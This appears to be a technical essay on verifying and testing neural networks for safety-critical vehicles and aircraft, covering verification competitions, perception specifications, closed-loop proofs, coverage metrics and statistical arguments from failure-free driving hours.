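No known method avoids exponential growth on every network. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete, by turning a known hard problem, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies all of them.

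One such translation gives the network an input between 0 and 1 for each variable, with 1 meaning true. The clause "A or B or not C" becomes the unit ReLU(c − a − b), which outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. The first output, y₁, is 1 minus the sum of all these units, so it reaches 1 only when every clause is true. The second output, y₂, is used to exclude fractional inputs. It is the sum of ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) over all variables x, and each term is 0 at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive in between. An input with y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0 exists exactly when the 3-SAT problem has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

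NP-completeness concerns the worst case, so people have to measure how well verification works on useful networks. Programs solve large 3-SAT problems from industry every day. The 2025 competition included 100 networks that encode random 3-SAT problems with up to 100 variables, and three of the seven tools answered all of them correctly.

### Scale

Biondi and colleagues set verification aside because of "severe scalability issues". The best evidence on scalability comes from VNN-COMP, a competition held every year since 2020. In 2025, seven tools worked through 25 collections of problems, or benchmarks, on rented computers of equal cost. Each problem consisted of a network, a property and a time limit, and the time limits within a benchmark could total at most six hours. A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150.

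The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, answered 2,575 of the 2,699 problems in the main track, or 95%. This is impressive, but 40% of the problems came from one benchmark, safeNLP, whose networks have only about 4,000 weights. The 124 problems it failed to answer all involved networks that classify images. An answer is also not necessarily a proof. In 1,082 cases α,β-CROWN found a counterexample, which means that the network did not have the property. Its results on six of the benchmarks, two of them from a second track for less widely supported benchmarks, show how much the outcome varies:

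| Benchmark | Weights | Inputs | Time limit | Proofs | Counterexamples | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| safeNLP (sentence classification) | 4,000 | 30 | 20 s | 433 | 647 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| TinyImageNet (small photographs) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 s | 137 | 38 | 25 |
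| Vision transformers (small photographs) | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 480 s | 0 | 43 | 2 |

The number of weights is a poor guide to difficulty. In another benchmark, with networks of up to 67 million weights but only two inputs, five tools solved every problem. α,β-CROWN also solved all 18 problems about VGGNet-16, an image classifier with 138 million weights. It did worse on the vision transformers, which are about 2,000 times smaller. That comparison is a little unfair, because the people who proposed the transformer benchmark had removed the problems that a basic verifier could solve and most of those with counterexamples. Still, difficulty depends mostly on how many units remain undecided over X and how loose the bounds become. The Relusplitter benchmark demonstrates this by rewriting networks to have more undecided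 units while computing the same function. α,β-CROWN failed to solve 22% of the benchmark's problems, which include some on the unaltered networks.

The objection that verification does not scale largely no longer applies to small controllers. The first attempts on the ACAS Xu problems took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2025, three tools solved all 186 problems within the time limit of just under two minutes per problem. Each network has 300 units, so the theoretical worst case is 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰, but branch and bound evidently has to examine only a tiny fraction of them.

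The objection still applies to a car's perception network. The closest network to a pedestrian detector in the competition was a simplified version of the object detector YOLOv2, which replaced most of the original network with a much smaller one and took images of 52 by 52 pixels. α,β-CROWN answered 61 of the 72 problems for this network, but an ordinary high-definition camera image has about 770 times as many values as those images. The benchmark with the largest input, 1.2 million values, had six problems, and both tools that solved them found only counterexamples. So a faster verifier may mostly show that networks violate the properties being checked. The traffic-sign networks label up to 96% of German test images correctly, yet 43 of the 45 robustness properties were false.

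A proof is unreliable if the verifier has bugs. The organisers of the 2025 competition counted wrong answers in two ways. By the less favourable count, five of the seven tools gave wrong answers: SobolBox (437), CORA (20), NNV (19), NeuralSAT (17) and PyRAT (2). α,β-CROWN and nnenum gave none.

SobolBox accounts for most of the errors because it samples inputs and searches near the worst ones instead of computing guaranteed bounds. Its developer describes its "safe" verdicts as high-confidence but unsound. On safeNLP, it had 795 proofs under the organisers' more lenient count, but at most 433 of the properties can be true, so at least 362 of those proofs were wrong. Sampling missed hundreds of counterexamples even though these networks have only 30 inputs and a single hidden layer of 128 units.

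The tools that do compute bounds made fewer errors, but some are worrying. One benchmark, SoundnessBench, consists of 50 problems in which the proposers hid a counterexample, so any proof must be wrong. CORA returned proofs for 18 of them and NeuralSAT for 12. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples, but its own team had proposed the benchmark. Researchers are developing verifiers that write out each proof for a separate program to check, and Kaulen and colleagues list requiring such proofs as a longer-term goal of the competition. Engineers would then have to trust only the checker, which can be much simpler than the verifier.

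VNN-COMP 2026 had thirteen tools from eleven teams, and α,β-CROWN won again. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still describe neural network verification as an open problem.

### The missing definition of a pedestrian

A verifier needs X and Y in mathematical form. The inputs of an ACAS Xu network include distances, angles and speeds, so an engineer can express "the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching" as a few inequalities. Nobody can write inequalities on pixel values that hold for exactly the images that contain a pedestrian. Such inequalities would themselves be a pedestrian detector, so the network would be unnecessary.

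Local robustness avoids the problem by starting from a photograph that a person has already labelled. In the vision-transformer benchmark, each of 3,072 pixel values can move up or down by one step out of 255. In ordinary digital images, that gives each value up to three levels and allows up to 3³⁰⁷², or about 10¹⁴⁶⁶, different images, too many to test one by one. But they all look the same to a person, and a proof about them does not apply to a photograph of a different pedestrian.

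Some researchers have replaced pixel changes with changes that have a physical meaning. The MetaRoom benchmark tests whether a network still recognises an indoor object when the camera moves or turns slightly. α,β-CROWN solved 99 of its 100 problems. But the movements are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre, which a car at 60 km/h covers in 0.6 microseconds.

A more ambitious reply is to define the images with a second neural network, called a generator. In one benchmark, the generator takes a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and draws the view from a car with another vehicle that far ahead. Another network estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier treats the two as a single network with five inputs and checks whether the estimate agrees with the distance given to the generator. Three tools solved all 21 problems, with 9 proofs and 12 counterexamples.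 A related benchmark does the same for a network that steers a taxiing aircraft by camera. The generator's inputs are the aircraft's sideways position and heading error, plus two numbers for the surroundings. α,β-CROWN proved 59 of the benchmark's 60 properties.

This turns a question about pixels into one about distances and angles, which is what a safety argument needs. But the proof covers only images that the generator can draw, so it excludes a person in a dark coat beside a parked trailer if the generator never draws one. Somebody would have to show that the generator's images include everything the camera will capture, which is the original problem applied to the generator instead of the detector.

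Engineers can also settle for partial specifications. Collins Aerospace contributed networks that estimate how much longer an aircraft component will last, and asked, among other things, whether the estimate moves in the right direction as the sensor readings change. Six tools answered all 62 of these problems. The networks violated 23 of the properties, which is useful for the people who trained them to know. VNN-LIB 2.0, a specification language that the competition adopted in 2026, can express a wider range of such properties, including some that involve several networks. It makes existing specifications easier to write down, but nobody has a specification that defines what a pedestrian looks like.

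Proposals for "Guaranteed Safe AI" would combine a mathematical model of the world, a safety specification, and a proof that the AI system meets that specification. Bloomfield and Rushby consider them speculative. This seems fair for a car driving among pedestrians, because both the model and the specification would have to describe what pedestrians look like or else assume a working perception system.

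### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

Most verifiers ignore the rounding errors described in the previous section, and two papers have shown that this can lead to false proofs. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) built networks that were far less robust than a leading verifier calculated, and used the same technique to hide a backdoor from the verifier. Their networks were artificial, but in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2021) started from an ordinary trained network and found inputs on which it broke a robustness property that a verifier had supposedly proved.

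The competition's organisers met the same problem in 2025, when they discovered that a counterexample could violate a property on one computer but not on another. In earlier years they had accepted counterexamples that missed the specification by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property and another refute it, and both answers would count as correct.

The 2026 rules require a counterexample's input to satisfy the specification exactly, and a fixed version of a standard program computes the network's output. If that output meets the conditions only to within 10⁻⁴, the tool that submitted the counterexample keeps its points, but the counterexample no longer counts as evidence against a tool that found a proof. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise and concede that borderline cases still depend on the software and hardware.

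Verifiers have a good reply, which is to prove the property with room to spare. If a unit adds n products, standard error analysis limits the total rounding error to about

n · r · (|w₁x₁| + … + |wₙxₙ|),

whatever the order of the additions. Here r is about 6 × 10⁻⁸ for 32-bit numbers and 10⁻¹⁶ for 64-bit numbers. For a thousand products no larger than 1, the error is at most 0.06 in the 32-bit format and 10⁻¹⁰ in the 64-bit format. A verifier can add this amount to its bounds at every unit. In the two-unit example, the proof of y ≤ 1 leaves a margin of 0.5 below the required 1.5, which no rounding could use up. Networks designed to exploit rounding rely on very large numbers that nearly cancel. These would make the error term huge, so a careful verifier would fail to find a proof, which is much better than finding a false one.

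PyRAT's developers state that their tool already accounts for floating-point arithmetic. Doing so loosens the bounds, so the tool can prove fewer properties. The verifier's assumptions must also match the number format of the chip in the vehicle, since some accelerators use shorter formats with larger errors. Floating-point error looks like an engineering problem with a known solution that most tools have not yet adopted, and it gives little reason to reject verification in principle.

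### From the network to the closed loop

Even a valid proof about a network's output may not show that the plant is safe, and ACAS Xu is the standard example. The system advises an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft. Its original design used a large lookup table, which researchers compressed into 45 small networks. Each network takes five numbers describing the encounter and scores five possible advisories.

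Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks. Each covers a single piece of advice, although a collision results from a sequence of them. One property sensibly requires that the network not advise "clear of conflict" if the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. A network could satisfy this property and still advise a turn in the wrong direction, or switch its advice between left and right every second until the aircraft collide.

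Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe*, examined sequences of the networks' advice by working backwards from collisions. They divided the possible states into small cells and checked which cells could lead to a collision. Their assumptions favoured the system, with perfect sensors, an aircraft that followed the advice instantly, and an intruder that flew in a straight line. Where they could not prove safety, they made the cells smaller, until they found encounters in which the networks steered the aircraft into a collision. The result concerns an early prototype and does not show that any system in service is unsafe. But by then researchers had used these networks for years to demonstrate progress in verification, and most of that work had not addressed whether the aircraft would collide.

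In *closed-loop reachability*, the verifier starts with a set of initial states and computes every command the network could issue from them. It then uses the equations of motion to compute every state the plant could be in at the next control step, and repeats the process from those states. If none of the sets contains an unsafe state, the plant is safe for the period analyzed.

Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe an annual comparison of tools for this task. In one of its twelve benchmarks, a network with five layers of 20 units controls a car's speed behind another car. When the car in front starts to brake, the cars are 79 to 100 metres apart and both are travelling at 30 to 32 metres per second. The tools must show that for five seconds the distance never drops below 10 metres plus 1.4 seconds' travel at the following car's speed. Since the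 network issues a command every 0.1 seconds, the verifier must pass its set of states through the network and the equations 50 times. If each step made the set only 5% too wide, it would be more than eleven times too wide at the end. Much of the research is therefore about describing the sets in ways that keep this growth small.

The comparison also includes a vertical counterpart to ACAS Xu, whose nine networks advise a pilot to climb or descend. The property to be proved is that the aircraft never come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other, which is much closer to what passengers care about. The *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* noted better results than in the year before, with some tools up to ten times faster. Even so, Sasaki and colleagues describe reasoning about networks inside a physical system as a key challenge, and say that very large networks remain out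 of reach.

*Learned safety certificates* can extend the guarantee beyond a fixed period. A barrier certificate is a function B that assigns a number to every state x of the plant. Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, require three things of it:

1. B(x) ≤ 0 for every initial state.
2. B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state.
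3. B(x′) ≤ λB(x) for every state x that is not unsafe, where x′ is the next state under the network's control and λ is a constant between 0 and 1.

The plant starts with B at or below zero. B is positive in every unsafe state, so the starting state cannot be unsafe. The third condition therefore applies, and B is again at or below zero at the next step. The same argument applies at every later step, so the plant never reaches an unsafe state, however long it runs.

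Suppose a controller halves a car's distance x from the centre of its lane at every step. The car starts within 1 metre of the centre, and more than 2 metres is unsafe. The function B(x) = |x| − 1.5 meets all three conditions with λ = 0.5. It is at most −0.5 at the start and above 0.5 in every unsafe state. After one step it equals 0.5|x| − 1.5, which is less than the permitted 0.5|x| − 0.75.

For realistic plants nobody can guess such a function, so researchers train a second network to represent B and then verify the conditions. A training error cannot lead to a false proof of safety, because the verifier rejects a bad certificate. One way to verify the conditions over a continuous range of states is to check them at the points of a grid, with a margin based on a limit on how fast the functions can change between points. This is practical only for plants with few state variables. With 100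 points along each axis, a plant with two state variables needs 10,000 points, and one with six needs 10¹².

Bound propagation can handle some of the larger cases. The 2025 competition included 12 problems about certificates for control tasks with two to six state variables. α,β-CROWN answered all of them, proving half of the certificates valid and finding counterexamples for the others. It also answered all 80 problems about the stability of a small flying drone, but that benchmark's proposers had replaced the drone's equations of motion with a small neural network trained to approximate them. The proofs apply to the approximation, and the real drone may behave differently.

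A certificate also covers only the obstacles its designers anticipated. A truck parked on a certified route creates new unsafe states where B may be negative, which voids the guarantee. Lv and colleagues repair the certificate only in a region around the new obstacle, retrain the controller there if necessary, and then check that the old and new certificates fit together at the region's edge. This succeeded for all five new obstacles they tried on four benchmarks and took tens of seconds on average, while retraining everything from scratch mostly failed. The repaired controllers lost 16.2% of their performance score.

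Tens of seconds is acceptable for the mining and inspection robots that Lv and colleagues consider, because their obstacles stay in place for days and the robot can wait, but the car from the first section has 1.64 seconds. The method also relies on a perception system to report where the obstacle is, so the certificate does not cover an obstacle that the system has missed.

### Which objections have weakened since 2019

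When Biondi and colleagues wrote their paper in 2019–2020, they could reasonably dismiss verification for most networks simply because it did not scale. Scale is no longer a good reason to dismiss it for networks that choose commands from a handful of measured quantities. Such a network may take only seconds to verify, and for simple plants the proof can cover the closed loop. An engineer who gives such a network no safety credit today should have another reason, such as the software it runs on or doubts about the plant model.

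The closed-loop objection has weakened for the same kind of system, but every closed-loop proof still depends on equations for the plant and on assumptions about how others behave, such as how hard the car in front can brake. Designers of a conventional fallback controller also need a plant model to work out its recoverable set, so this dependence is not unique to networks. Both the floating-point objection and its remedy are better documented than they were in 2019.

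There has been little progress in specifying perception, and this is a bigger obstacle to verification than network size. Faster computers and better algorithms will probably let people verify larger networks, but even an instant verifier could not prove that a network detects all pedestrians until somebody defined which images contain one. Setting verification aside therefore still seems right for camera networks, although the usual reason, that the networks are too large, is likely to weaken as verifiers improve.

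Formal verification also has a limit that applies to networks of any size. A proof rules out bad outputs for inputs in X, but the safety target is a rate per hour on real roads. To show that a network meets that target, engineers must also know how often real inputs will fall outside X, which they cannot learn by analyzing the network.

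## Testing: the search for corner cases and the limits of counting failures

Engineers test a network either to find inputs on which it fails, so that they can correct it, or to estimate how often it will fail in use. The search for failures should concentrate on strange and difficult inputs, but an estimate needs inputs in the proportions in which they occur on the road. Otherwise, the share of failures in the test has no fixed relation to the number of failures per hour. A team that has found 5,000 failures by searching therefore knows a lot about how its network goes wrong, but not how often it will do so in use. If its cars have driven a million hours without an accident, the team has a rough idea of the rate but may know nothing about the failures still to come.

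### How a tool searches for corner cases

Searching for corner cases requires choosing which images to try and deciding whether each output is wrong, preferably without paying people to label every image. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) proposed a way to do both.

To choose images, they measured neuron coverage ("neuron" is another word for one of a network's units). Testers of ordinary software often measure what share of the program's code their tests have run. This is almost useless for a network, which runs much the same code for every input. In most of the networks that Pei and colleagues tried, a single random input ran all of the code but activated fewer than 10% of the neurons. A neuron counts as activated if its output exceeds a threshold t, and the neuron coverage of a set of test inputs is

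(number of neurons that at least one input activates) / (number of neurons in the network).

To recognise wrong outputs, they used differential testing. They ran several networks trained for the same task on the same image, and if the networks disagreed, at least one of them had to be wrong. The search goes like this:

1. Take an unlabelled image that all the networks put in the same class c, such as "car".
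2. Pick one network j at random, and one neuron n that no test has activated yet.
3. Compute how each pixel should change to increase Σₖ Fₖ(x) − λ₁Fⱼ(x) + λ₂fₙ(x). Here Fₖ(x) is network k's score for class c on image x, the sum runs over all networks except j, fₙ(x) is the output of neuron n, and λ₁ and λ₂ are weighting constants.
4. Change the image by a small step in that direction, and repeat until the networks disagree.
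5. Keep the image as a test case and start again from another one.

The first two terms lower network j's score for "car" while keeping the other networks' scores high, and the last term raises coverage. Like an adversarial attack, the tool uses the training calculation to change the input rather than the network, but it limits the changes to keep the image realistic. One limit allows only a uniform change in brightness, and another allows only small black rectangles that imitate dirt on the lens. With the brightness limit, the tool found a road scene where a driving network correctly steered left, but steered right into a guardrail when the image was slightly darker. Across 15 networks, the tool took about a second on a laptop to find each disagreement.

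Differential testing cannot detect a mistake that all the networks share. The three driving networks in the experiment were variants of one Nvidia design, and Pei and colleagues had trained all three on the same recordings, so the networks probably had quite a few mistakes in common.

Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017), in *DeepTest*, needed only one network at a time. They altered photographs of roads by blurring, rotating, shifting or brightening them, or by adding fog or rain, and kept the combinations of changes that raised neuron coverage. To recognise errors they used a metamorphic relation, a rule about how the output should respond when the input changes. Rain should not much affect which way the road goes, so the steering angle should stay close to the one for the original photograph. Their rule was

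(θ̂ − θₜ)² ≤ λ · MSE,

where θ̂ is the human driver's steering angle for the original photograph, θₜ is the network's angle for the altered one, MSE is the network's mean squared error on the original photographs, and λ sets how strict the rule is.

Tian and colleagues tested three networks that had placed second, third and sixth in a public self-driving competition, and found thousands of violations. The mean squared error was 0.41 on the altered images that produced violations, against 0.035 on the photographs they came from. The tool had selected those images for their large errors, which weakens the comparison. Not every violation is a mistake, either, since Tian and colleagues acknowledge that rotating a photograph by 30 degrees may change the correct steering angle.

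Both tools find failures that engineers can use to improve a network. Pei and colleagues raised classification accuracy by up to 3% by retraining on the images their tool produced.

### Whether coverage tracks faults

Neuron coverage is meant both to help find failures and to measure how thoroughly a network has been tested. If it worked as hoped, a team that reached 95% coverage could claim to have explored most of the network's behaviour and would have a reason to stop testing.

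The early evidence for this was thin. Tian and colleagues showed that neuron coverage varies with the steering angle, but the correlation was 0.78 for one network and only about −0.1 for the other two, and a link between coverage and outputs is little evidence about faults. Sekhon and Fleming (2019), in *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning*, cite experiments in which 25 random inputs activated nearly all of a network's neurons, and report that they still found corner cases after coverage had reached 100%. Coverage also depends heavily on the threshold above which a neuron counts as activated. In a six-neuron example from *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020), the same input gives 67% coverage at a threshold of 0 and 17% at 0.75.

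Coverage-guided tools find many failures, and *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2019) suggests that this is because their search is adversarial. In the paper's preliminary study, adversarial examples turned up throughout the space that the coverage measures divide into cells, while natural images were very sparse in it. A tool that pushes images towards wrong answers would then find many failures whether or not it also tried to raise coverage.

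Harel-Canada and colleagues tested more directly whether sets of test images with higher neuron coverage contain more successful attacks. They added a reward for activating more neurons to two standard adversarial attacks. By varying the reward's weight and other settings, they produced 2,095 sets of test images for eight networks, two of them driving networks. Coverage and attack success had a strong positive correlation in only 2 of 64 results, and a negative correlation in 33. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural, with negative correlations in 44 of 64 results. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) summarises an experiment in which Yan and colleagues retrained networks on images from a coverage-driven tool. The networks' quality did not rise along with coverage in that experiment either.

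Harel-Canada and colleagues acknowledge that these results do not show that coverage is useless. Their "defects" are successful adversarial attacks, which are only one kind of failure. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, complain that research on coverage has looked at little else and has largely ignored ordinary, unaltered inputs that a network gets wrong. They also point out that a test set of only edge cases may reveal many faults and still have low coverage, so even a sound coverage measure need not rise with the number of faults found.

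Kim and colleagues mainly criticize a newer measure called Neural Coverage, which replaces the threshold with the spread of the neurons' outputs. For a single neuron, the measure is the variance. Two tests with outputs of 10 and −10 give a variance of 100, but adding two more with outputs of 5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5, so running more tests can lower coverage. To prevent this, the measure's inventors ignored any test that lowers the score, but that makes the score depend on the order of the tests. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same images 20 times, the lowest score was up to 10.42% below the highest. The measure also has no maximum, so testers cannot use it to decide when to stop.

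Measuring how well tests cover the inputs may be more useful than measuring how well they cover the neurons. Kim and colleagues mention one such measure, Input Domain Coverage, which uses a second network to describe each image by a few features and counts which combinations of those features the tests include. They report that it correlates strongly with fault detection. But no comprehensive benchmark of real neural network faults exists for comparing such measures, so researchers have to plant artificial faults. Biondi and colleagues described measuring test coverage for networks as an open problem in 2019–2020, and it remains one.

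### Why repairs leave no bound

Suppose a search finds 1,000 failures in each of two networks, and engineers fix all the failures it found. One network started with 1,100 failures and the other with a million. The search reports look the same because the number of failures found depends on how long the tool ran as well as on how many existed.

Even a complete list of the remaining failures would not give a rate. If a car meets situation i on average rᵢ times per hour, and the network fails in it with probability qᵢ, the failure rate is

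r₁q₁ + r₂q₂ + r₃q₃ + …

A search finds situations in which q is large, regardless of r. Discovering the slightly darkened road scene does not help determine whether it occurs every evening or once in the lifetime of the fleet.

Bloomfield and Rushby describe a statistical model by Bishop in which finding and fixing faults greatly improves long-run safety under plausible assumptions, even if some repairs are imperfect and the fleet keeps operating in the meantime. How quickly safety improves depends on how the remaining failures are distributed.

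Suppose a network fails in 50 kinds of situation, and a car meets each kind once in 10,000 hours. The network's failure rate is then 5 × 10⁻³ per hour. If we generously assume that engineers perfectly fix each kind of failure as soon as one of their cars meets it, they will have fixed nearly all of them after 100,000 hours of driving, and the expected failure rate will be about 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour.

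Now take a second network with the same initial rate but a *heavy tail*, which means that rare situations are so numerous that together they matter as much as common ones:

| How often a car meets each kind | Number of kinds | Failures per hour at the start | After 1 million hours | After 10 million hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 10⁴ hours | 10 | 0.001 | 0 | 0 |
| Once in 10⁵ hours | 100 | 0.001 | 0 | 0 |
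| Once in 10⁶ hours | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.0004 | 0 |
| Once in 10⁷ hours | 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.0009 | 0.0004 |
| Once in 10⁸ hours | 100,000 | 0.001 | 0.0010 | 0.0009 |
| Total | 111,110 | 0.005 | 0.0023 | 0.0013 |

After a million hours, the engineers have fixed about 2,700 kinds of failure but only roughly halved the failure rate. Another nine million hours reduce it by less than half. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a team could fix failures steadily for years and still be far from 10⁻⁷. Bloomfield and Rushby observe that difficult situations on the road do not seem to become fewer, which suggests that driving is more like the second case.

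The team can at least estimate how often its cars will meet kinds of situation they have never met before. If the cars have met s kinds exactly once in n hours, then s/n, known as the Good–Turing estimate, is a good estimate of that rate. In the heavy-tailed example, s would be about 2,300 after a million hours, which gives the correct rate of 0.0023 per hour. But it is hard to decide what counts as a kind. An engineer may count a person in a dark coat beside a trailer and a person in a dark coat beside a van as the same kind of situation, even though the network may respond to them differently.

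### What failure-free hours prove

An estimate avoids the need to list situations at all. Engineers simply run the system under realistic conditions and count. If failures occur independently at an average rate of λ per hour, the probability of none in n hours is e^(−λn). Suppose there have been none. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of λ at which such a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

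e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n.

The aviation target for a single catastrophic failure condition is a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. To support that rate, n must be 3 × 10⁹ hours, which would take a thousand units running day and night about 340 years.

Bloomfield and Rushby calculate this differently. They say that after n hours without a failure, and with no other information, the chance of another n hours without one is about 50–50. They therefore ask for 10⁹ hours, which would take a thousand units well over 100 years. One way to get their result is to treat all values of λ as equally likely before the test. After n clean hours, the chance of another m clean hours is then n/(n + m), which is one half when m equals n. The same assumption gives a 95% chance that λ is below 3/n, so the two calculations are consistent about the evidence and differ only in the level of confidence required.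 A 50% chance is not much confidence for an airliner, and raising the chance of surviving another 10⁹ hours to 75% would take 3 × 10⁹ clean hours.

The test can also reject systems that meet the target. A system whose true failure rate is exactly 10⁻⁹ per hour has only a 5% chance of running for 3 × 10⁹ hours without a failure. To have a 90% chance of passing, its failure rate would have to be about 28 times lower than the target.

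A single failure raises the bound from 3/n to only about 4.7/n, so Bloomfield and Rushby seem to overstate the number of tests needed after a failure when they call it "astronomical". The bigger problem is that engineers will want to fix whatever caused the failure, and then they have a new version to test.

This is a particular problem for networks, because developers retrain them often. Suppose a company has 1,000 cars running continuously and retrains its network once a month. Each version gets about 730,000 hours, which supports a bound of only 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour even if no failures occur. To support 10⁻⁷ within the month, the company would need about 41,000 cars. It can reasonably argue that the new version resembles the old one, and run the new version on every recorded scene the old one handled correctly. But this carries over only part of the old evidence, and there is no standard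 way to calculate how much.

The formula also depends on the test conditions. A million hours of driving on dry roads in one city, for example, provide little evidence about driving in snow. Bloomfield and Rushby write that even for a modest target such as 10⁻³, an engineer would have to justify that the tests are a random sample of real use, that the test equipment reproduces the real environment, that somebody correctly judges every test result, and that the future will resemble the past.

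### What fleets can show

A thousand aircraft cannot gather 3 × 10⁹ hours in any reasonable time, but the target for cars is less demanding. To demonstrate a rate of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, a company needs 3 × 10⁷ hours without a death. A thousand cars running continuously would collect those hours in 3.4 years, and ten thousand would need about four months. A large company could operate fleets of this size, so the claim that testing cannot demonstrate the required safety is much weaker for cars than for aircraft.

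How much weaker depends on the target. Demonstrating a rate of one death per billion miles takes three billion miles without a death, or about 11 years for 1,000 cars at 30 mph. A company that only wants to show that its cars are no worse than human drivers, who have a little over 10 fatal accidents per billion miles, needs slightly under 300 million miles, or just over a year for the same 1,000 cars. Showing that cars are 100 or 1,000 times safer than human drivers, targets that Bloomfield and Rushby find plausible, would take between 30 and 300 billion miles.

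Shorter driving records are weaker evidence of safety. Tian and colleagues wrote in 2017 that autonomous cars had already driven millions of miles without human intervention. But even ten million miles without a death would support only an upper bound of 300 deaths per billion miles, about 30 times the human rate.

Less serious accidents are more common, so a fleet's crash record can be used to estimate their rate much sooner. Suppose human drivers would have had 100 injury crashes over the distance that a fleet of robotaxis has covered, and the robotaxis had 20. The 95% confidence interval for a count of 20 runs from about 12 to 31, so the reduction is between 69% and 88%, provided the figure for human drivers is accurate and comes from similar roads. This would be solid evidence of a benefit, but it would not establish the rate of fatal accidents, because a network may avoid the ordinary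 collisions that injure people and still make a rare mistake that kills someone.

Bloomfield and Rushby describe an accident in San Francisco that shows how odd such cases can be. A human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw the person under a self-driving Cruise taxi, which then dragged the victim several yards. Cruise lost its licence to operate in the city, probably in part because of its poor initial response. The accident is a single entry in a table of crash rates, and a fleet could have driven a very long way without meeting anything like it.

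If the car has a guard that stops some of the network's bad commands, a clean driving record supports a claim about the safety of the whole car. It does not bound how often the network issues bad commands, so it is not evidence that the network would be safe with a different guard. The company also has to put the cars on public roads to obtain the record, so somebody has to accept the risk before the evidence exists.

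### What simulation can show

Simulation avoids this risk and can also reduce the number of hours, mainly by leaving out the uneventful ones. Suppose a pedestrian steps in front of a car once in 1,000 hours of driving. To keep this situation's contribution below 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, the probability of a fatal mistake in each encounter must be below 10⁻⁴. By the same rule of three, 30,000 simulated encounters without a fatal mistake would support that claim with 95% confidence. Those encounters would take 30 million hours on the road.

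This is the strongest argument for scenario-based testing, and it is a good one for situations engineers know about. It requires a reliable figure for how often the situation occurs, which fleets can supply. The simulated encounters must also vary as real ones do, and the network must respond to simulated images as it would to real ones. Networks that generate images can help with realism. Harel-Canada and colleagues mention DeepRoad, a tool that found new faulty behaviour by using such a network to turn ordinary road scenes into rainy or snowy ones. But as in formal verification, doubt remains about scenes the generator never produces.

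Recent benchmarks mostly use simulation to make comparisons. Fail2Drive's paired routes, for example, are valuable for developers, but they were designed rather than randomly sampled from driving, so a network's score on them cannot be converted into failures per hour.

Situations that the simulator leaves out limit the whole method. If they occur once in a million hours and the network fails in all of them, the failure rate is at least 10⁻⁶ per hour, however long the simulator has run. If the distribution of situations has a heavy tail, most of the danger may lie in situations nobody has thought to simulate.

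### How confidence in a design reduces testing

Aircraft manufacturers test for far fewer hours because they already have confidence in the design. *Conservative Bayesian inference* is a way to calculate how much confidence is justified by combining that prior confidence with the test results.

Let p be the probability, before any testing, that the software has no dangerous faults, so that its failure rate is zero. With probability 1 − p it has faults and fails at some unknown rate λ. After n hours without a failure, the chance of another m hours without one is

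[p + (1 − p)e^(−λ(n + m))] / [p + (1 − p)e^(−λn)].

Nobody knows λ, so the method uses whatever value makes this chance smallest. For a future period ten times as long as the test (m = 10n), the results are:

| Prior confidence that there are no faults | Guaranteed chance of another 10n clean hours |
|---|---|
| 95% | 96% |
| 90% | 93% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 1% | 2% |

Without that prior confidence, and with all failure rates equally likely, the chance of 10n more clean hours after a clean test of n hours would be n/(n + 10n), or 9%. Bloomfield and Rushby can say that someone may expect those 10n hours because they assume 95% confidence in the design. The table also shows that nearly all of the final confidence comes from the prior. An engineer who is 95% sure before the test that there are no faults is already 95% sure of an unlimited number of clean hours, and the test adds only a little over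 one percentage point.

Bloomfield and Rushby combine this with what they call bootstrapping, in which each year's experience supports a larger fleet the next year. If the first year's fleet will run for 10⁵ hours in total, 10⁴ hours of testing are enough to begin with, so a new system does not need evidence for 10⁹ hours on its first day. Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety, objects to bootstrapping that relies only on tests and accumulated driving, but accepts it if there is justified confidence in the design beforehand. Bloomfield and Rushby agree with him that early users bear a greater risk, and consider this ethical as long as the risk is tolerable from the start.

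Experience gives some support for high prior confidence that conventional aircraft software meets its safety requirements. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) state that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify this, although the industry mostly uses code reviews, static analysis and testing. The confidence does not extend to the requirements, to which they trace the accidents. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the requirements had not dealt properly with the failure of a single sensor.

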